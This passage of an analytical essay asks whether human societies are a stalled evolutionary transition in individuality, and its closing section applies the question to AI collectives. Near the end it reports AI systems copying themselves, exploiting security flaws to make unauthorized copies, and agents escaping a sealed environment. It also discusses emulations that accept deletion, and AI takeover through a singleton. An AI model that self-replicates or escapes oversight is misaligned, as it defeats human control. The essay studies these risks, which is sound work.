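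Villages are better candidates than bands because they have firmer boundaries. Nejad Kourki replies that even the earliest permanent settlements exchanged objects and ideas over long distances.

Sterelny also has doubts about the selection of individual skills and ideas. A young hunter learns from several adults and from practice, so the resulting skill has no single parent. Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, think he underestimates copying. Children could not learn a language without copying other people's words, and a football fan can copy a chant from a whole crowd. Skills and words may therefore have clearer lines of descent than Sterelny allows. This supports applying selection to culture, but it doesn't show that societies reproduce, because people can pass on a chant without the crowd producing new crowds.

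Sterelny proposes instead that people adapt by changing their surroundings and leaving the results to the next generation. A child who grows up among half-finished tools can learn toolmaking partly by handling them. Lewens (2024) likewise argues in *Cultural Selection* that selection is not necessary to explain why practices improve, and emphasizes people's own agency. If they are right, a society can become well adapted without competing against other societies.

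### Clan extinction in New Guinea

The best-known figures on how often small societies die out come from New Guinea. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson collected them in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995) to test whether competition between groups could spread customs that benefit a group.

In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin summarizes how often clans died out. Among the Mae Enga, a farming people of the highlands, 18 percent of clans died out in a 25-year generation. The rates for other peoples ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7 percent. Typically, a clan died out when it lost a war with a neighbor and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

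The table shows how long these extinctions would take to spread a useful custom from 10 to 90 percent of clans. This simple calculation assumes that only clans without the custom die out, and that surviving clans, with or without it, are equally likely to split, replace the extinct ones and pass on their own customs.

| Clans that die out per generation | Time for the custom to spread |
|---|---|
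| 1.6% (lowest rate) | About 6,800 years |
| 16.7% (median) | About 600 years |
| 31.3% (highest rate) | About 290 years |

These times are too short, because clans with the custom would sometimes die out too. If the custom only halved the risk of dying out, from 20 to 10 percent per generation, it would take more than 900 years to spread.

Supporters of cultural group selection can cite the extinction rates as evidence that groups disappear often enough for selection to act on them. The rates also suggest that clans reproduce more often than countries do, since new clans must replace extinct ones for the number of clans to stay about the same. Skeptics can reply that a process that takes centuries to spread one custom cannot explain rapid adaptation. At 900 years per custom, only about 13 customs could have spread one after another in the 12,000 years that Carmel studied. Several customs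 could spread at the same time, but the same extinctions would then have to eliminate the bad versions of all of them.

Turchin, who supports cultural group selection, argues that the size of the competing groups matters. New Guinea has had farming for almost as long as the Middle East, and its wars were very deadly. By one estimate, 35 percent of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes. Yet large states did not develop there. Turchin thinks this is because the fighting was mostly between clans that spoke the same language. Whole language groups seldom died out, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. War could therefore favor stronger clans but did little to favor customs that united a whole people.

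He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian languages, then Turkic and Mongolic peoples, and later Russians spread over thousands of kilometers. Competition between large groups was much stronger on the steppe. But a people that spreads over a plain is growing, like McShea's aspen. It has reproduced only if it leaves separate daughter societies.

The fate of defeated clans also weakens the comparison with organisms. An animal's cells die with it, but most members of a defeated Mae Enga clan could still have children in their new homes.

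### Traditions as the new individuals

Some supporters accept that human groups are poor candidates for the new individual and look elsewhere. Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, look at groups of traditions, which are behaviors that people learn from one another.

Their main example is early humans eating large animals about two million years ago. People had to find suitable stones, make tools, obtain a carcass and butcher it. Toolmaking was much less useful without stones or meat, so each tradition was more likely to survive as part of a set of traditions. Chimpanzees have simpler sets. Some use a strong tool to open a termite mound and a more delicate one to extract the termites, but each of these traditions can also exist without the other.

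A tradition persists if people keep practicing it and reproduces if others learn it. Davison and Michod suggest that if a tradition would do badly alone but helps its set of traditions spread, it may have transferred its fitness to the set, as a cell does to the body. They conclude that their analysis supports the idea of a transition in human culture, though they have found no clear reproductive division of labor among traditions or among people.

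Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like traits than like individuals. A cheetah's speed and its skill at stalking also depend on each other, but nobody considers the pair an organism.

This objection is weaker than it seems. Davison and Michod's proposed "bio-cultural individual" is made up of people together with their traditions, so it does include living creatures. Nejad Kourki also accepts the joining of separate genes into chromosomes as a standard transition in individuality. Genes, like traditions, are things organisms have, but they could become parts of a larger unit because they were copied. A tradition that people copy might qualify in the same way.

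A better objection is that people and their traditions do not reproduce together. Davison and Michod point out that children inherit their parents' genes whatever traditions the parents practice. A child can learn butchery from a neighbor, and one band can learn it from another without exchanging members. But when a cell divides, its daughters inherit both its own genes and its mitochondria. Davison and Michod also acknowledge that the boundaries of a set of traditions are unclear and that modern sets may have no limit on their size.

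Timing is another difficulty. Davison and Michod argue that humans imitate accurately enough for whole sets of traditions to be inherited. They focus on the change from simple stone tools to more refined handaxes, which first appeared about 1.7 million years ago. But Moore and Tennie think copying probably played no major part in making the early handaxes, and they date the first signs of it to about 800,000 years ago, though they consider the question unsettled. If they are right, one of the requirements for a transition was missing for the first 900,000 years of handaxes.

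### Communities that divide like cells

Claes Andersson and his coauthors answer the problem of reproduction in more detail. They call their proposed individual a sociont. *Did human culture emerge in a cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?*, by Davison, Andersson and colleagues, compares its origin with that of the first living cells.

In a common model of how cells began, a membrane enclosed self-copying RNA molecules. When the membrane grew too large, it split, and each half received a similar mixture of RNA. The researchers suggest that early human communities acted like these membranes for traditions, which spread easily within a community but seldom crossed to another. When a community became too large to manage its conflicts, it split into two roughly equal parts that kept similar traditions.

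Inheritance of this kind could be quite reliable. Suppose 6 of a community's 60 members can make a certain tool, and the community splits at random into two groups of 30. The chance that all six end up in the same group is about 2 percent.

Nejad Kourki raises three objections. First, it is unclear whether a sociont is a group of people or a way of life. Second, there is no obvious reason to think that socionts reproduce. Third, their size is uncertain. If socionts are bands, people and ideas pass between them too easily, and if they are language groups, they are not cohesive enough.

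Davison and colleagues answer the first objection fairly clearly. They define the sociont as a community's culture considered as an individual, and they treat the people as separate individuals who live in partnership with it. Two years later, Davison and Michod instead proposed a combined individual, so supporters of a cultural transition have yet to agree on what the new individual is.

The second objection does not account for the splitting of communities, which is a reason to think socionts could reproduce. But the evidence for such splitting is thin. The researchers infer the process partly from chimpanzees, whose communities rarely split, and they say such splits need more study.

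The slowness of the process matters less for socionts than for states, because Davison and colleagues place the start of the transition about 2.5 million years ago. If communities split once a century, there would have been time for 25,000 generations of communities since then, compared with 120 in Carmel's 12,000 years.

The researchers have in mind something like a chimpanzee community, whose members separate into small parties and come together again. Such a community could be larger than a band and smaller than a language group. It is harder to tell whether its boundaries were firm enough. Early stone tools of the same type appear across a wide region, and several species may have made them. Davison and Michod mention that toolmaking knowledge may have passed between groups and even between species, though individual discovery could also explain part of the pattern. If knowledge did pass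 so freely, communities did not keep their traditions well separated.

Even if socionts existed, a person would be the partner of a culture, somewhat as a bee is the partner of the flowers it pollinates, and not a part of society as a cell is part of a body. The sociont is therefore a possible exception to Nejad Kourki's claim that the theory does not apply to culture, but it gives little support to the view that nations are turning into organisms made of people.

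### Copying a neighbor's institutions

Many supporters of cultural group selection think a society can leave cultural offspring without splitting, because its neighbors may copy its institutions. Copying could spread institutions much faster than group extinction could. If a third of the clans without a useful custom copied it in each generation, the custom would spread from 10 to 90 percent of clans in about 135 years, even if no clan ever disappeared.

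Societies seldom copy each other completely. Carlos Santana and colleagues argued in a 2016 commentary that less successful groups usually adopt only some of another group's traits, as when people combine parts of two religions. A town that adopts its neighbor's god but keeps its own laws, festivals and marriage customs is still much the same town, so only the god's cult has reproduced, not the neighboring society.

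Selection might still improve the institutions themselves. Sterelny questioned this in an earlier book, arguing that a group's customs depend on each other too much for selection to change them separately and that there were too few groups. Birch and Buskell reply by comparing customs with bows. Changing the length of the string can spoil a bow unless the length of the wood changes too, but an intelligent maker can see this and adjust both. They think a shaman who has led a ritual many times may be able to improve it in the same way.

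They suggest that such deliberate changes could partly make up for the small number of groups, though finding out would take detailed modeling. Suppose 20 groups each try one change per generation. If one change in 1,000 is useful, they will find a useful one every 50 generations on average, or every 1,250 years. If people's insight raises the share to one in 20, they will find one every generation.

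This is a good reply to the claim that selection on culture must be slow, although it means that much of the improvement comes from people's insight. It doesn't answer Nejad Kourki's main point, because the bow and the ritual improve without the society reproducing.

Nejad Kourki thinks the same argument counts against cultural group selection in general, but the evidence does not support that broader conclusion. Customs that help a group can spread because its members have more children or because outsiders copy the customs, and neither process requires the group to reproduce as a whole. The lack of daughter societies is a much more serious problem for the claim that societies are becoming evolutionary individuals.

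### What remains of major transitions

Nejad Kourki wants to keep some of the comparison between biology and history. The broader idea of a major transition, which also covers new ways of passing on information, such as language, may apply to human history.

The explanations would have to suit human societies. Researchers could study people's interests with the same kind of game theory that biologists use for cooperation among cells. Groups may also have something like an interest in growth, even if they have none in reproduction. A kingdom can gain from conquering a valley, and its rulers may organize it for that purpose, even if it never founds another kingdom.

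Nejad Kourki also mentions processes with no clear counterpart in biology. Graeber and Wengrow use the word schismogenesis for people deliberately rejecting their neighbors' customs to be different from them. Turchin has proposed that new military technologies, such as chariots and firearms, made larger states possible. Historians and archaeologists can investigate both ideas without first deciding whether a society is an individual.

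## What the word "stalled" adds

A stalled transition is one that began and then stopped before the group became an individual. When Stearns asked in 2007 whether humans were in this position, he was asking about their history as well as how well they cooperate. A description of human societies today cannot, alone, show whether a transition began and stopped or never began.

### A direction, a process and an obstacle

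Saying that a transition has stalled involves three claims. One is that it had a direction, so that groups at this stage are more likely to become more integrated than to stay as they are or break up. Biologists could establish this only by following many lineages. The theory of major transitions doesn't by itself imply such a direction. *Time for a revision?*, a blog post about criticisms by Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell, argues that if the theory encourages people to picture life as a ladder, it does so despite what its main proponents wrote.

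Calling the transition "stalled" also implies that it was once under way. Evidence for this would have to come from several dates and show people depending more and more on one particular group to leave descendants. Growing cooperation would not be enough, because reciprocity and good institutions can also produce it.

The last claim is that something stopped the process. To support it, researchers would need to show when the change slowed and identify an earlier cause. McShea quotes Stearns's suggestion that the transition may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy", and in his book plan Stearns points to the rise of farming. If farming was the obstacle, peoples who never took it up should have gone further in the transition. The Agta and the BaYaka still forage, and the households in their camps have low relatedness to each other too. But they are only a rough check, because they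 have dealt with farmers for a long time.

Carmel dates the main changes to the period after farming began, which is when Stearns suspects they stopped. In Carmel's figures, the largest society grew from thousands of people to millions in 1,300 years, starting 5,800 years ago, and then took 4,400 years to grow from millions to billions. Whether the process stalled depends on how integration is measured. Someone who uses size would say that it started late and later slowed down, while someone who uses relatedness would say that it ended before the first cities.

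### Slime molds

The cells of the slime mold *Dictyostelium* live alone until food runs out, then gather to build a stalk topped with spores. The slime mold belongs to a group of about 150 species. In the best-studied species, at least a fifth of the cells go into the stalk and leave no descendants. A biologist seeing this for the first time might think the cells were evolving into a multicellular organism.

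It has been developing for a very long time. *Cold climate adaptation is a plausible cause for evolution of multicellular sporulation* (Lawal, Schilde and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the two main branches of these slime molds separated 519 million years ago, give or take 140 million. That is roughly when the main groups of animals appeared. The branches' common ancestor already built small fruiting bodies.

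One of the four major groups of slime molds did go further. Its members gained new types of cell to support the stalk and the spores. They also lost the ability to survive a famine alone by forming a cyst, a single cell inside a protective wall, so they came to depend more on gathering into groups. Two living species from this group shared an ancestor about 400 million years ago, according to *Comparative genomics of the social amoebae Dictyostelium discoideum and Dictyostelium purpureum* (2011), so the change is probably at least that old. Yet all members of the group still spend most of their lives as single cells.

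Lawal and colleagues also offer a reason why the arrangement works as it is. They stored spores and cysts for up to a year at several temperatures. Both survived equally well at 22 °C. In dry frost at −20 °C, all the cysts died within days, while some spores lasted three months or more. Species from cold climates also tended to have hardier spores. The researchers suggest that forming spores in fruiting bodies evolved to survive the cold, perhaps in response to the ice ages between 720 and 580 million years ago, though the dating is too uncertain to confirm this. They think the cells may have started gathering for a different reason, such as escaping predators. If the arrangement protects cells from predators or the winter, there is no need to see it as an unfinished attempt at something else.

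Wilmsen and Kost's classification of living things allows for such cases because it treats functioning as one body and sharing one line of descent as separate criteria. The crawling slug that slime mold cells form before they build the stalk is one body, but its cells have separate lines of descent. Wilmsen and Kost found no example of the reverse, parts that share a line of descent but function as separate bodies, and they suspect that bodies may always merge first. A supporter of a human transition could find this encouraging, because people's economic dependence on each other might be that first merger. But slime molds' lines of descent have not merged even after hundreds of millions of years, so the second merger need not follow the first.

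### Birds that stay home and bees that turned back

In cooperative breeding, animals help raise young that are not their own, often while putting off having any themselves. According to *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience* (2017), it has evolved many times, in birds, mammals, fish and insects, so it has no single age. The title suggests that young birds first stay with their parents and later begin to help them.

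Many species live in families without helping. Young Siberian jays, for example, stay in their parents' territory for up to three years but do not feed their younger siblings. *What drives cooperative breeding?* (2017) reports that, of 3,005 bird species surveyed, 31 percent lived in families without helping and 13 percent lived in families and helped. Some of the species that don't help may start in the future, and some may have helped in the past and stopped. The survey can't distinguish them from species that will stay as they are.

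Researchers disagree about whether any cooperative vertebrate has completed a transition. West and colleagues list cooperative vertebrates among the groups that have not, while Carmel counts naked mole rats, which live in colonies with a breeding queen, among those that have, alongside ants and bees.

Bees provide the best evidence because related groups evolved differently from the same starting point. *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* (Cardinal and Danforth, 2011) reconstructs the history of honeybees, stingless bees, bumblebees and orchid bees. Their common ancestor lived at least 87 million years ago and already had a simple society with queens and workers. Honeybees and stingless bees separately evolved much more complex societies, while bumblebees kept a simple one. Orchid bees lost theirs, and most now live alone or share a nest without castes. A biologist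 who studied only the common ancestor could not have predicted which of these outcomes would follow.

Turning back can even be the most common outcome. According to *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* (2007), another family of bees, the halictines, gained social life three times and lost it as many as twelve times. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that societies eventually pass a point of no return, because their members have adapted to social life in too many ways to give it up. If so, a lineage that has not reached that point may be as likely to go back as forward.

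The bees also cast doubt on the idea of steady progress. Carpenter bees and their relatives have had societies for about 100 million years, since the mid-Cretaceous, but they evolved true worker castes only twice. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees with Only Two Origins* (2012) argues that if castes required a slow accumulation of social traits, they should have appeared more often in recent times, and they didn't. The alternative is a threshold that a species crosses only when several unusual conditions coincide. Time alone does not bring a species closer to such a threshold, so "stalled" would be the wrong word for a species below it.

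Biologists' vocabulary may make the mistake easier, because a society described mainly by the castes it lacks can easily seem unfinished. In *Social evolution and casteless societies*, Dew, Tierney and Schwarz observe that researchers have paid little attention to terms for egalitarian animal societies, although changes between these and societies with castes appear to be common.

### Why a half-way state is hard to recognize

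"Half-way" makes sense only if we know both ends. Biologists know both ends for a caterpillar because they have watched many caterpillars become butterflies. Nobody has watched a species like ours become a larger individual, so nobody knows what fraction of such species do.

There is also a statistical reason to expect most partial cases to be lineages that stay partly social for a long time. Suppose half of the lineages that become partly social move on to something else after 5 million years, and the other half stay partly social for 100 million. At any moment, about 20 of every 21 partly social lineages will be the long-staying kind, because they remain in that state 20 times as long. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever staying lasts much longer than passing through.

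This argument has limits, because humans are not a random draw from such lineages. Large human societies are only a few thousand years old, too young to have shown that they are stable in the way slime molds are. A skeptic who calls modern society a stable end point is therefore also guessing about the future.

McShea avoids the guess by leaving unfinished transitions aside. His first alternative is that humans have not gone far and are unlikely to go much further, because selection between societies is probably too weak. His second is that they have gone far by a different route.

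A stall, in Stearns's sense, requires selection between groups that was once strong and then weakened. Neither alternative quite fits this. If selection between societies was always weak, there was never much of a process to stop. If humans took a different route from cells and bees, those cases don't show where it leads, and nobody can say how much of the route remains. McShea's evidence doesn't rule out a stall, but most of it concerns what people are like now, and it would look much the same if selection between groups had never been strong.

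### A scale without a destination

Biologists can still measure partial change without assuming where it will lead. McShea's scale of minor transitions scores organisms on the features they have. *Volvox*, with its specialized cells, ranks above *Gonium*, but this doesn't imply that *Gonium* is evolving into *Volvox*, or that *Volvox* is evolving into an animal.

Researchers can also use such a scale to test whether evolution tends to move upward. Major transitions are too rare for reliable statistics, but minor ones are much more common. *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* (2004) proposed using family trees of living groups to compare how often lineages moved up and down. In most groups the two rates did not differ detectably, and in several, moves down were more common. Small samples can hide a real difference, so evolution may still have an upward tendency.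 But anyone who says a half-way species was heading upward needs evidence about that species.

Scoring human societies at several dates would help show whether a transition has stalled. If the scale counts only physical differences between members, a forager band, the city of Uruk and a modern state all get the same score, so there was no rise that could have stalled. If it counts learned roles, the score rises steeply after the first cities and is still rising.

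### A forecast that could justify itself

Carmel offers a bolder view of where the process is heading, predicting that social control will rise, and fall only after a collapse. He suggests testing this by counting the new regulations a government issues each year.

That count would need care, because a government may issue many rules about food labels while it stops telling people whom they may marry or what they may print. The part of Carmel's prediction about collapse is more useful because it rules something out. A country that gradually relaxed its control over speech, religion and travel while remaining prosperous and intact would be a counterexample.

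Other evidence is harder to use because Carmel thinks opposing readings of it both fit his hypothesis. Some scholars believe modern societies make people safer, healthier and freer, while others believe they take away people's autonomy. In his view, a more cohesive society might both look after its members better and control them more tightly. This is plausible, since a body also feeds and restrains its cells. But a skeptic would expect the same mixture from any rich state with an efficient government.

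The early cities that Nejad Kourki cites from Graeber and Wengrow show that complexity doesn't always require tight control, but they don't show whether complexity usually increases control. Nejad Kourki worries that people may stop resisting a loss of freedom they consider inevitable. That would complicate any test of the prediction, because control would rise partly as a result of people believing the theory, and the rise would then seem to confirm it.

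This makes recent decades a poor period for testing the prediction. Older records would be safer, especially those from before the 19th century, when Herbert Spencer and others popularized the idea. Carmel suggests studying court cases between individuals and the state, which could work well wherever enough of these older records survive.

### Measurements that could tell the difference

The best defense of the idea of a stalled transition is that it leads people to measure things they otherwise would not. Researchers could adapt methods from biologists who study simpler organisms.

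One method is to look for ratcheting traits, which help a cell that lives in a group but harm one that lives alone. If each such trait reduced a lone cell's fitness by 10 percent, a cell that left the group after ten of them had evolved would have only about 35 percent of its solitary ancestors' fitness. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (2016) suggests that these traits could stabilize groups early in a transition as well as late, though its model does not explain why selection would favor them. For humans, researchers could compare how many surviving children people have after leaving their society with how many similar people have who stayed. A growing disadvantage for those who left would be a sign that a process was running.

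Another method is to compare family trees. Wilmsen and Kost recommend it for hosts and their microbes, because partners that always pass to the next generation together end up with matching trees. If societies once reproduced as wholes, their laws, rituals and languages should also have branched together.

Researchers must also separate a group's own traits from the combined traits of its members. *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation* (2025) warns that a trait can benefit a group and still be a by-product of what its members do individually. A country's average income is calculated from individual incomes, while its courts' power to overrule parliament depends on how people interact. Even a chess club has rules that depend on how its members interact, so finding such rules in a society would not be enough to show that a transition is under way.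 The rules would also have to become more numerous and pass from parent societies to daughter societies.

The table lists what each description of humans would lead one to expect.

| Measurement over many centuries | A transition that started and stopped | A cooperative species not in transition |
|---|---|---|
| How separate groups are, judged by who deals with whom | Separation increased, then decreased | No lasting increase |
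| How often societies found daughter societies | Often at first, then seldom | Seldom throughout |
| How many surviving children people lose by leaving their society | The loss grew, then leveled off | No lasting growth |
| Whether laws, rituals and languages share a family tree | The trees matched, then diverged | The trees never matched closely |
| How hard it is to change one's role | Harder for many generations, then no harder | Varies with technology and law |

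Even if the results fit the middle column, the cause of the halt would still be unknown. If migration and trade stopped the transition by blurring the boundaries between groups, the transition should have continued in societies that stayed isolated. Rapa Nui, which Polynesian farmers settled in the 12th or 13th century, is one possible test case, but its roughly 20 generations of isolation before Europeans arrived may have been too few for any difference to show.

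## Whether the human case tells us anything about AI collectives

Many of the obstacles to a human transition exist because nobody can copy a person. A child has two parents, takes years to grow up, and may then join another society. AI developers, by contrast, can run as many identical copies of a program as they have computers for. Some writers therefore expect AI collectives (groups of AI agents, often copies of one model) to become larger individuals even if human societies never do. Others start from the same theory and expect a world of many separate minds.

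### Copied minds

An early version of the argument is about emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular person's brain well enough to do that person's job. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

He begins with productivity. People do their best work when they are rested and free of distractions. The owner of an emulation could save it in that state, run a copy for an hour, delete the copy, and repeat. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks, but only if the copies accept deletion. Some might, because they would regard an identical copy as a continuation of themselves. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that people would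 survive if a machine destroyed their bodies and built exact replicas elsewhere.

Competition would then spread this attitude. Emulations would multiply until they earned only enough to rent the computers they ran on. Suppose the rent is 10 an hour and most emulations earn 10. A lineage that accepts deletion and earns 12 can pay for more copies, which drives up the rent until the others can no longer pay it and stop running.

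In Shulman's most extreme example, a country could destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than routine deletion, because new copies could replace the lost ones. If the population doubled every two weeks, it would recover in less than seven.

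Shulman thinks such groups would make it easier to create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge. Copies restored regularly from one saved version could staff an army or a police force without their loyalties drifting. Rival superorganisms could also enforce treaties through joint teams of inspectors, and reset the inspectors' memories so they could not reveal a country's secrets.

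The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that both evolution and human organizations have produced strong loyalty mainly on small scales. The parts of one brain share values more fully than the members of a family do, and a team shares them more fully than a nation does. Copying might not remove this limit. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge again, and a group that keeps restoring a single version that is good on average may do worse at each task than a specialist would.

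Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could supply most of the gains. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other people, and applying the same rights between copies of one person would cost little extra. He concludes that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones, but sees no reason to expect one to take over the world.

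Shulman's argument is most convincing where contracts are hard to enforce, as with treaties or the theft of improved emulations. To establish that superorganisms would win in general, he would have to show that shared loyalty achieves more than contracts do and that this advantage keeps growing with group size.

### One supermind or many minds

Unlike emulations, most of today's AI agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Their behavior depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. In an openly speculative essay from September 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects such systems to move toward "another major transition in individuality" and merge into what he calls a supermind.

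He thinks the difficulty of communication and coordination has limited the growth of human organizations. Human brains exchange information slowly, so each person needs a full set of mental abilities. AI systems are easy to copy and might exchange parts of their internal states directly. A supermind could therefore load a skill only when it needed it, as a programmer calls a function from a library.

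Millidge supports this with a simple model of selection. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, S is how successful the policy is, and β is the strength of selection. The share of agents that follow a policy is proportional to

e^(βS).

Suppose one policy has a success of 1 and the only alternative has 0.9. The share of agents using the better policy is 52 percent when β is 1, 73 percent when β is 10, and more than 99.99 percent when β is 100, so strong selection leaves almost no diversity.

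According to Millidge, frequency dependence is largely why life on Earth has not collapsed into one perfect organism. How well a strategy works depends on how many others use it. When a predator becomes very successful, for example, its prey grows scarce and evolves defenses. This limit would disappear if greater intelligence were an advantage against every opponent, because the most intelligent system could copy any rival's strategy. It could then become a supermind that runs specialists for every task as parts of itself, like the cells of an animal. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would keep those parts working for the supermind, as policing keeps cells working for the body.

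Much depends on what he calls the internalization gap, the benefit of independent minds that a supermind could not get by running the same minds as its parts. If the gap is zero and selection is strong, he expects everything to collapse into one mind. If it is large, many minds could last. Nobody has measured the gap. Millidge once expected specialized systems to become more important, but he now thinks he was wrong, because general ones are increasingly dominant. This weakens Hanson's point about specialists.

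In a January 2026 essay, Millidge listed more practical influences. A leading AI could shut out its rivals only if it improved itself quickly relative to its lead. If training a successor takes four months and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader completes only one round of improvement before the rival reaches where the leader started.

In a footnote to the later essay, he compares today's swarms of AI agents to slime molds. The comparison supports his forecast less than it may seem to, because slime mold cells have come together and separated for hundreds of millions of years without forming permanent bodies.

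Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) appeal to the same transitions in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They call the idea of AI as one enormous mind "almost certainly wrong". In their account, each leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organization: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and even more AI agents, in something that grows like a city.

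Part of their evidence is a study in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced internal debates between different points of view without being trained to. The debates helped explain why these models did better on hard problems. But each debate took place within one model, so the finding is as consistent with a supermind as with a city.

The forecasts differ because Millidge emphasizes cells' loss of independence, while Evans and colleagues emphasize the growth of communication. In the accepted transitions in individuality, the parts lost their independence, so those cases resemble Millidge's supermind more than they resemble a city. Evans and colleagues rely on the broader idea of a major transition, which doesn't require anything to merge.

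### AI that evolves

A transition in individuality also requires natural selection. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios in which AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as farmers decide which cows to breed. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common.

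Small programs have already evolved without a breeder selecting them in a sealed digital world called Tierra, where they copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites.

Breeding AI may not be safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that did not help them escape human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Imperfect attempts to stop self-copying programs could also backfire by favoring the programs that resist them, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. For example, a filter might destroy 99 percent of ordinary programs but only half of a resistant variant that starts as one in 1,000. If the survivors multiply back to the original number after each round,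 the variant makes up about 5 percent of the population after one round, 71 percent after two and 99 percent after three.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that evolution outside human control would be dangerous but thinks AI is not close to it. He and Simon Friederich had already compared AI with domesticated animals in *The Selfish Machine* and conceded that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they went feral. Boudry's main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests the result. People chose the tests, so they still decide what succeeds. Boudry adds that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

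The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to write software and reach other computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but it could allow evolution to begin. They also warn that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, so testing may miss rare and disastrous failures.

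In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits. He also thinks today's models gain nothing from deceiving anyone, because successful deception does not lead to more copies. Commenters on his essay pointed out that agents running OpenAI models had recently broken out of a sealed environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape makes uncontrolled copying more plausible, but evolution would also require the escaped programs to produce copies that differ from each other and the more successful variants to keep spreading.

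Both sides agree on what the danger would look like, so measurements could narrow the dispute. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess whether a whole system of agents has become able to evolve, as well as what its model can do.

Even uncontrolled evolution would not by itself be a transition in individuality. AI programs could evolve for a long time as separate competitors, as many bacteria do. In *The evolution of AI* (2026), on the website Open Forum, the biologist Rob Brooks notes that AI systems are growing more complex and that teams of agents make it less clear what counts as a "single" AI. He adds that similar changes occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition.

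### People and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) considers it "highly improbable" that humans will come to live like ants or bees, but he can readily imagine a transition that combines humans and AI into a new kind of individual. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If each child also received a device with software copied from the parents' devices, selection could act on the genes and the software together.

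Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, took the idea further. As the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* explains, they compare such a union with the merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey then described three possible routes:

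- AI systems that do not reproduce could influence which people leave the most descendants. Rainey thinks this could push humans toward a transition but not complete one, because the combination of people and AI would have no offspring.
- AI systems could reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form lasting partnerships with people.
- Parents could pass AI systems to their children under a stable social rule, so that each child inherited both.

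Rainey classes today's language models as systems that do not reproduce. Families hand down phones and accounts, but a child can switch to another company's AI at any time, so the human and AI lines of descent are not tied together. The same problem weakens the proposal that people and their traditions form a single individual. Rainey describes what could happen under rules that do not yet exist.

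### From humans to AI

Writers who apply the theory to AI may have any of three arguments in mind:

- Humans are climbing a ladder of transitions, and AI will finish the climb.
- Obstacles stopped humans partway, and AI lacks those obstacles.
- AI meets the conditions for a transition by itself.

If human societies are not in a transition, the ladder argument fails because AI has no unfinished human step to complete. Evans and colleagues come closest to this argument when they write that AI "extends this sequence" of social leaps. Their sequence makes sense under the broader definition, since language and writing changed what people could pass on, and AI may do so again. But past leaps do not guarantee another, and we cannot tell from them whether the minds involved in a new one would merge.

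Millidge relies on the argument about obstacles when he attributes the limits of human organizations to coordination costs. He may be right about organizations, since better communication makes it easier to run a large company or state. But employees who could communicate effortlessly would still have children of their own, so coordination costs don't explain why they haven't become parts of a larger individual.

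Stearns's obstacles, such as migration and low relatedness, might not affect AI either. The comparison can suggest that AI groups might grow larger than companies, but not that AI would resume a stalled human transition, because nobody has shown that such a transition ever began.

Whether AI can meet the conditions on its own does not depend on humans, just as whether an alga could evolve a body does not depend on how far wasps have come. AI systems would have to make copies of themselves that differed and passed on their differences. Their groups would have to produce new groups, and members would eventually have to be able to leave copies only through the group. Someone who believes that human societies have never taken a step toward a transition could still believe that AI will complete one. Rainey's position is similar, since he doubts that humans will form colonies like those of insects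 but takes seriously the idea of a union between humans and AI.

Shulman's emulations would meet some of these conditions, because their earnings would pay for more copies and their lineages would compete. It is much less clear that today's AI agents meet any of them.

### Copies and relatives

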